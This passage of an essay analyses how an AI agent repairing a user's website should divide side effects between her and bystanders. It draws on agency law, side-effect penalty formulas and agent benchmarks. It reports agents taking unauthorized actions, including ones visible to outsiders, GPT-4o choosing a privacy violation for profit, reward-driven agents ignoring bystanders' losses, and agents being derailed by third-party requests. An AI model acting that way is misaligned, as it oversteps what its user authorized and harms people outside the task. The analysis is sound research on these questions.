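**Compensation.** Suppose an hour offline costs Ruth £50 and each of the other three businesses £30. The rebuild would cost her £200, while the switch would cost the others £90 in total. She could pay them that £90 and still be £110 better off than with the rebuild. But the others should decide whether to accept an hour offline in exchange for money. The agent could offer them £40 each, and if all three accepted, everyone would gain. If they don't reply in time, promising to pay them anyway makes the switch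 easier to justify, but less so than their agreement would. If Ruth won't pay, the agent has another reason to rebuild.

### Four hours for Ruth or one hour for each of three strangers

If the agent has asked everyone it can and found no better option, and nobody will pay compensation, the four candidate answers give different results. The table's result for equal shares depends on the assumption that the agent can combine the two methods, so that each minute that all three businesses are offline spares Ruth four minutes.

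| Candidate answer | Ruth's time offline | Each stranger's time offline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beneficiary bears the harm | 4 hours | None | 4 hours |
| Equal shares | 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 3 hours 12 minutes |
| Coin toss | 4 hours or none | None or 1 hour | 3.5 hours on average |
| Least total harm | None | 1 hour | 3 hours |

To find the equal share, let *t* be the number of hours each stranger is offline. Ruth is then offline for 4 − 4*t* hours, and the shares are equal when

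4 − 4*t* = *t*

so *t* is 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. If the agent can't combine the methods, equality in time offline favours the switch, because a gap of one hour between Ruth and the others is smaller than a gap of four. Equality in the effects of the agent's act favours the rebuild. Compared with waiting for the engineer, the rebuild leaves Ruth 44 hours better off and the others unchanged, a gap of 44 hours. The switch leaves her 48 hours better off and each of them an hour worse off, a gap of 49.

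The beneficiary principle favours the rebuild only if it discounts Ruth's hours enough. If the agent multiplies her four hours by a weight *w*, it should rebuild when 4*w* is less than 3, or when *w* is below 0.75. Someone who thinks that being the beneficiary matters only as a tie-breaker would therefore choose the switch. At a weight of 0.2, which corresponds to the five-to-one ratio, Ruth's four hours count as 0.8, well below 3, so the agent should rebuild.

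Even someone who cares only about the total harm might choose the rebuild, because an interruption causes trouble however short it is. When a site goes down, its owner has to find out what is wrong and reassure customers. Ruth has already had that trouble, but the switch would bring it to three more people. If it is as bad as *c* hours offline, the switch does as much harm as 3 + 3*c* hours offline, while the rebuild still does as much as 4. The switch does less harm only if *c* is less than a third of an hour, or 20 minutes.

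Neither company's guidance clearly selects one of the four. Because Ruth didn't specify a method, the stricter standard that Askell and Carlsmith apply to Claude's own choices would count against the switch. Claude would also be taking the sites offline directly, which would count against it too. But the harm is small and reversible, and adding up the hours favors the switch by one hour. OpenAI's 2025 preference for minimal disruption doesn't settle the choice, since the rebuild prolongs one disruption and the switch causes three new ones. If Ruth then told an OpenAI model to make the switch, the guidance on side effects would not prevent it, because users can override that guidance.

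### How an agent differs from a rescuer

Unlike an intervening army, the agent can ask the person it is helping which harms she would accept. OpenAI compares an agent to a consultant who must agree with the client on the scope of work, the permitted actions and the costs. If Ruth would rather wait two days than have the site rebuilt, the agent should leave it alone. But her refusal to bear the four hours means only that she doesn't want that rescue, and it doesn't entitle her to the switch.

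**The agent may not know whom it is harming.** The agent may see only three account numbers, one of which could belong to a clinic that patients contact in an emergency. Suppose one site in a hundred is so important that an hour offline does as much harm as 500 hours at an ordinary business. The expected harm to each unknown site is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 5.99

or about 18 hours for all three. That is more than four times the cost of the rebuild, so a helper who cares only about the total should also choose the rebuild. The agent knows far more about Ruth, and can ask her if it is unsure. Uncertainty is therefore often a reason to put the cost on the user, provided she can recover from it.

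**Most of the harms are small and compensable.** Eggert's objections to the beneficiary principle are weak here, because Ruth will certainly be better off after a four-hour rebuild than after a two-day wait, and nobody has wronged her. But small harms also weaken the case for sparing bystanders completely, because people plausibly have a duty to accept minor inconveniences for one another. And although £30 is easy to compensate, few people would bother to claim it, so many small losses will go uncompensated.

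A company that sets an agent's default makes the same choice for millions of users, much as Kauppinen's programmer does for every car. This supports the argument for pooling risks to some extent. If every business used an agent and had equally frequent failures, a default of minimizing total loss would cut the average loss per failure from four hours to three, and everyone could expect to gain.

But some people will never use an agent. Suppose every business's site fails once a year, half the businesses use agents, and the agents always make the switch. That makes one switch a year for every two businesses, and each switch takes three hours from other sites. If the switches hit businesses at random, each business loses an average of 1.5 hours a year. A business with an agent loses those 1.5 hours instead of the four it would have spent rebuilding. A business without one loses 1.5 hours on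 top of its own repairs. The policy reduces the total time lost, but partly by shifting losses onto businesses that get no benefit from agents.

Repetition can also turn a trivial harm into a serious one. A user who asks a plumber for a quote takes perhaps five minutes of his time, which is a normal part of his business. A person writing her own emails might contact three plumbers, but an agent can contact three hundred. If a thousand agents each ask the same plumber for a quote that their users are unlikely to accept, he will need about 83 hours to answer them. Each user could permissibly have made her request herself. The company that designs the agent is better placed than any single user to notice the problem, and it could tell the agent to contact a few plumbers at a time.

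### The case for a loyal agent

A serious argument against giving an agent any such concern for fairness is that it should do the best it can for its user within the law, and leave courts, legislatures and other institutions to protect everyone else. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, to AI. A human agent has a fiduciary duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. The agent may not exploit gaps in the instructions to serve itself or a third party without the principal's consent. Ruth's instruction didn't specify the method, so an agent that used that gap to spend four hours of her time for the sake of strangers could look disloyal.

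*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives two examples of this worry. In one, an agent is trained on the developer's own definition of harmlessness, and the user loses a benefit as a result. In the other, a platform tells the agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. The paper treats both as failures of loyalty and concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except when an action would break the law.

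The two scenarios raise a problem for anyone who wants fair agents. If Ruth's site is down for four hours, she can't easily tell whether the agent was sparing her neighbours or saving its developer money. Loyalty gives her a simpler standard to hold it to. It also prevents a few companies from deciding how much millions of people owe to strangers, which voters and courts usually decide in a democracy. In time, the three businesses may also have loyal agents to bargain with hers.

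However, a lawyer can fight hard for her client partly because the other side also has a lawyer and a judge is watching both. Nobody represents Ruth's neighbours when her agent chooses a method, and they may never find out why their sites went down. The law also works poorly for £30 losses, which nobody will sue over.

Agency law covers more than loyalty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that it addresses three parties: the principal, the agent and the third party. If the law always favoured principals, they could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the rest, leaving other people with the losses. But the rules that prevent this depend on what the third party knows about the agent's relationship with the principal. They suit a supplier who signs a contract with Ruth's agent better than a business that has never heard of either of them.

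The same paper describes loyalty as a duty to put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own. An agent that spares the neighbours gains nothing by it, so in that sense it isn't being disloyal to Ruth. Loyalty to Ruth also doesn't permit the agent to do what she may not do herself. The agent can address the remaining worry about gaps in the instructions by telling her what it proposes to do and why.

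Openness would also help with hidden motives. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, conversational AI systems currently owe their users no fiduciary duty. The paper proposes that an agent with such a duty should disclose any conflict of interest. If the hosting company were paying the developer to avoid switches, Ruth should know.

The two views still disagree if Ruth hears the explanation and insists on the switch. A defender of loyalty would have the agent obey, since the switch is lawful. If Ruth couldn't permissibly take three hours from other people to save four of her own, insisting doesn't make it permissible, and the agent should offer only the rebuild. Refusing seems right when the harm to outsiders would be serious or the agent can't tell how serious it would be. When the agent knows the harm is a brief interruption, it is more reasonable to let Ruth override a default of sparing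 the neighbours, because the moral limit is uncertain and she may know something about them that the agent doesn't.

Institutions can often set that limit better than an agent can. If a restaurant charges £10 for each late cancellation, a loyal agent has a reason not to reserve ten tables, because the user would have to pay £90 to cancel nine of them. The hosting company could cap the time its customers may take from one another, or require compensation for each hour. Until it does, the agent's default may be the only thing protecting the other three businesses.

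## Can an agent be trained and tested to divide side effects fairly?

A company can instruct its agent in writing to spare outsiders, but the agent's behaviour also depends on what its training rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward. Suppose developers score Ruth's agent only on how quickly it gets her website back, subtracting one point for every hour the site stays down. Rebuilding the site scores −4 and moving it to the shared server scores 0. The hours that the other businesses lose don't affect either score, so the agent learns to move the site whether they lose three hours or three hundred.

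*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Language-model agents still have this problem. Of those that *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) compared in text-based games, the agent without ethical steering scored the most points and committed the most ethical violations. *Loyal Agents* (2026), on training agents to protect their users, includes a judge that scores a reply by "the user's overall benefit". This is reasonable in a negotiation, but such a judge would also score the switch higher.

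### Penalties for closing off possibilities

Developers can't list every side effect in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty instead:

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how much the agent has disrupted the world, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate *d*, the agent compares the present state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

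*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

*R* measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. The formula averages the loss of reachability over all *N* possible states *s* and ignores any gains. Breaking a vase brings a penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

A side-effect penalty with a badly chosen baseline can be worse for a bystander than no penalty, as one of their experiments shows. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise eat it and make the starting state unreachable. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is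 the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With inaction as the baseline, the agent scored close to 1.

Turner and colleagues replaced reachability with the agent's ability to pursue other goals, an approach called attainable utility preservation. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

penalty = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

where *Q*ᵢ is the reward the agent could expect if it took that action and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. The agent's reward is then

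*r* − *λ* × penalty / scale

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty and the scale is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ for doing nothing. In one test, a person paced back and forth across the agent's route. An agent with only the task reward went straight to its goal and bumped into the person, while an agent with the penalty reached the goal without doing so. Nobody had told it to avoid people, and its 30 extra goals were random.

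However, the formula doesn't include the person's own prospects. The agent avoided contact because it would have removed the person from the simulation and so changed what the agent itself could achieve later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended the method to other ways of scoring actions and adjusted *λ* during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. These changes help to set how cautious an agent should be, but they don't determine whose losses it should consider.

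### Rewards that include other people

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, added other people's prospects to the reward directly. When the agent finishes its task, it receives

*α*₁ × *r*₁ + *γ* × Σ *α*ᵢ × *V*ᵢ

The first term is the agent's own reward multiplied by a weight. *V*ᵢ is the future reward that person *i* can expect in the state the agent leaves behind, *α*ᵢ is the weight on that person, and *γ* discounts later rewards.

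In their example, three travellers are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden. The garden belongs to the second traveller, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the first traveller gives the owner a weight of 0, he walks through the garden. At a weight of 1, he goes round. At a weight of 10, one trespass counts as a loss of 200, so he spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third traveller to take the longer route too.

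In one experiment, two agents had to share a key to finish the same job. The first agent's reward included the second agent's reward multiplied by a weight.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest weights, the first agent left with the key and the second could never finish. At a slightly higher weight, the first agent returned the key, losing 1 point but sparing the second a loss of 90. Above a weight of 1, the first agent let the second use the key first. The total is −58 in both of the last two rows, so only the weight determined who had to wait.

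### An hour for Ruth or an hour for the florist

A similar choice can arise between a user and a bystander. Suppose Ruth's agent can repair her website in two equally quick ways. One interrupts her email for an hour, and the other does the same to a florist who uses the same server. Let *u* be the hours of email Ruth loses and *b* the hours the florist loses. A penalty on total impact subtracts *β* × (*u* + *b*), which is *β* either way. The agent has no reason to prefer either repair, and would choose whichever one became a second faster. Relative reachability has the same problem if both interruptions close off equally many states, because the average doesn't depend on who loses those possibilities.

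The florist may do worse than this. Suppose the task reward reflects Ruth's satisfaction, which falls by one point for each hour without email. Interrupting her email for an hour then scores −1 − *β*, and interrupting the florist's scores −*β*, so the agent always interrupts the florist's. It would interrupt the florist's email for up to 1 + 1/*β* hours to spare Ruth one hour, or two hours if *β* is 1. A stronger penalty brings the agent closer to treating them equally but never gives the florist priority.

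Separate weights can do this. If the agent subtracts *α*ᵤ × *u* + *α*ᵦ × *b* and counts Ruth's satisfaction only once, the ratio *α*ᵤ/*α*ᵦ is the weight *w* from the beneficiary principle.

| Weight on Ruth | Weight on the florist | Corresponding view | Most hours Ruth would lose to spare the florist one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Only the user matters | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Only the total matters | 1 |
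| 1 | 5 | Beneficiary principle at five to one | 5 |

A developer who fills in the second column has taken a side in the moral dispute. Choosing the formula also means taking a side, because if the agent can divide the hour, unequal weights put all of it on one person, and equal weights make every division equally good. To get equal shares, the developer could use another formula in *Be Considerate*, which counts only the worst-off person. A lottery would need a separate instruction, because expected rewards leave out the fairness that Diamond saw in a coin toss.

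In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a simulated user in small grid worlds, giving no weight to a bystander who was pursuing her own goals. They measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, compared with a world in which the assistant acted at random. Across four kinds of assistant and two training objectives, with 100 layouts for each kind, the assistant reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of layouts. The 96 percent figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps. An assistant with the same powers, but rewarded for increasing the user's control over the future, reduced the bystander's influence in 27 percent of layouts.

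These rates include some failures to help. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves her there. A random assistant might free her by accident, so the measure counts allowing a harm the same as causing one.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that gave the user and the bystander equal weight. Of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly, and they write that there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize".

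Developers could ask the public how an agent should divide side effects. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that when a language model divides money on someone's behalf, people consider an even split most appropriate, as they do when a human divides it. That finding is about sharing a gain, though, and the florist, who already has working email, isn't asking for a share of anything.

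### How language-model agents treat third parties

Most recent tests of side effects measure whether an agent stayed within what its user authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An agent asked to move a meeting, for example, might also invite outside partners without being asked. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2 percent of runs but took an unauthorized action in 15.2 percent. In about half of the runs with an unauthorized action, or 7.6 percent of all runs, the action was visible to outsiders. The rate of unauthorized actions ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The test does not measure harm, so an agent that harmed outsiders only in ways its user had authorized would get a perfect score.

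Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, tested their company's assistant, Fo, against three models given only basic instructions. On 60 tasks containing traps, the three models avoided violations in 59 to 75 percent of runs and Fo in 94 percent. Some violations, such as putting a relative's diagnosis in a message others would read, affected third parties. But the test counts that disclosure as a violation because of the user's lack of consent, not the relative's.

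Third parties can also appear as a hazard. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) had people other than the user ask for changes to the task, such as a contact who suggests a different password. Across 16 models, these requests made agents fail 42.2 percent of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. An agent should ignore the contact. But a message from the florist asking the agent not to interrupt his email would also be a third-party request, and training agents only to resist such requests might teach them to ignore the people they harm.

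A few tests set a principal's interests against someone else's. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), models ran companies that could profit by violating their customers' privacy. In one example, GPT-4o could earn 44 units if it and a competitor both respected privacy, or 66 if only GPT-4o violated it, and it chose the violation. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) uses 270 scenarios in which following an approval rule lets a loss fall on an absent third party. Neither test lets the model move the same loss from the outsider to the principal.

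Other tests come closer to varying who bears the harm. *TrustMI* (2026) has one set of requests with consequences for another person and one with consequences for the user. But the requests differ, from a complaint about a supplier to a risky investment, so the harms are not the same size. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that language models preferred to spare passengers over pedestrians in hypothetical car crashes, whereas people preferred the reverse. Those models are now old, and they were answering questions, not doing a job for a user. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) puts 20 pedestrians in the road, so a model might spare them only because there are so many.

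None of these tests varies who bears the harm while keeping the total harm fixed, and no published test of language-model agents appears to do so.

### What a test of distribution would need

Experiments on people offer a model. *Mindfulness training reduces slippery slope effects in moral decision-making and moral judgment* describes a task in which participants choose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The participant always gets the money, but the shocks go to the participant in one set of 96 trials and to a stranger in an identical set. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that in a hypothetical version of the task, people chose fewer shocks in 46 percent of trials when the shocks would go to a stranger and in 37 percent when the shocks would go to themselves.

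A test for agents could use two versions of the case of Ruth and the florist. In one, method A interrupts Ruth's email and method B interrupts the florist's. In the other, the effects are reversed. Suppose the agent harms Ruth in 70 of 100 runs of the first version and 60 of 100 runs of the second. Then it slightly prefers method A, but in both versions it usually chooses the method that harms Ruth. The testers should also make the florist the user and Ruth the bystander, in case the agent spares the florist only because it treats email as more important to florists.

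They could then lengthen Ruth's interruption step by step. If the agent switches to harming the florist once Ruth's interruption would be more than three times as long as his, its *w* is about one third. In another version, Ruth would ask the agent to repair a charity's website as a favour, so she would still be the user but the charity would be the beneficiary. If the agent still harms Ruth rather than the florist, it isn't following the beneficiary principle, because neither of them gains from the repair.

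The test should also let the agent ask permission, divide the harm or decline the task, and record each of these separately, because an agent may avoid doing harm without having decided to. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) presented the same conflicts between a goal and a harm to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in several ways, from a one-word choice to a simulated mailbox. When the model had to discover the conflict by reading messages, it took fewer harmful actions, mostly because it never reached a decision rather than because it refused. So the testers should state all the facts in some runs and make the agent find them in others.

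### Hidden victims, different harms and opposed users

Giving weight to the florist's losses makes no difference if the agent doesn't know he exists. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that current agents lack a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom they serve, who else might be affected and what they owe to each. The hosting company could help by showing an agent who else uses a server before the agent changes anything. But the information needed to foresee harm may be scattered. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that they can detect only by combining two harmless facts. According to its subtitle, agents know about the harm and "commit it anyway", so identifying the victim may not be enough to prevent it.

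Comparing different harms is also difficult. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's rewards may be on very different scales. Multiplying all the florist's losses by ten has the same effect as multiplying his weight by ten, so a weight means little until the developer fixes the units. One way to build a common scale is to ask repeatedly which of two harms is worse. Jaipersaud and Creager did this with their model, and a single scale ranked the two harms the same way the model did in 98 percent of comparisons. This shows that the model's judgments were consistent, though they may not have been right. Developers could put the same questions to the people who might suffer the harms.

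*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that when several users share an agent, its actions may benefit some of them and harm others. If the hosting company ran one agent for both Ruth and the florist, only Ruth would benefit from her repair, so the case for sparing him would remain. But if both their sites were down and the agent could repair only one at a time, neither would be a bystander, and a queue or a lottery would be fairer than giving one person's harm more weight.

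When the person helped and the bystander have separate agents, there may be nobody with authority over both agents, as *MPAC* (2026) notes, and the better-equipped agent may act first. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that if agents for well-resourced users keep taking scarce appointments, the platform could limit how many each agent may take or set up priority queues.
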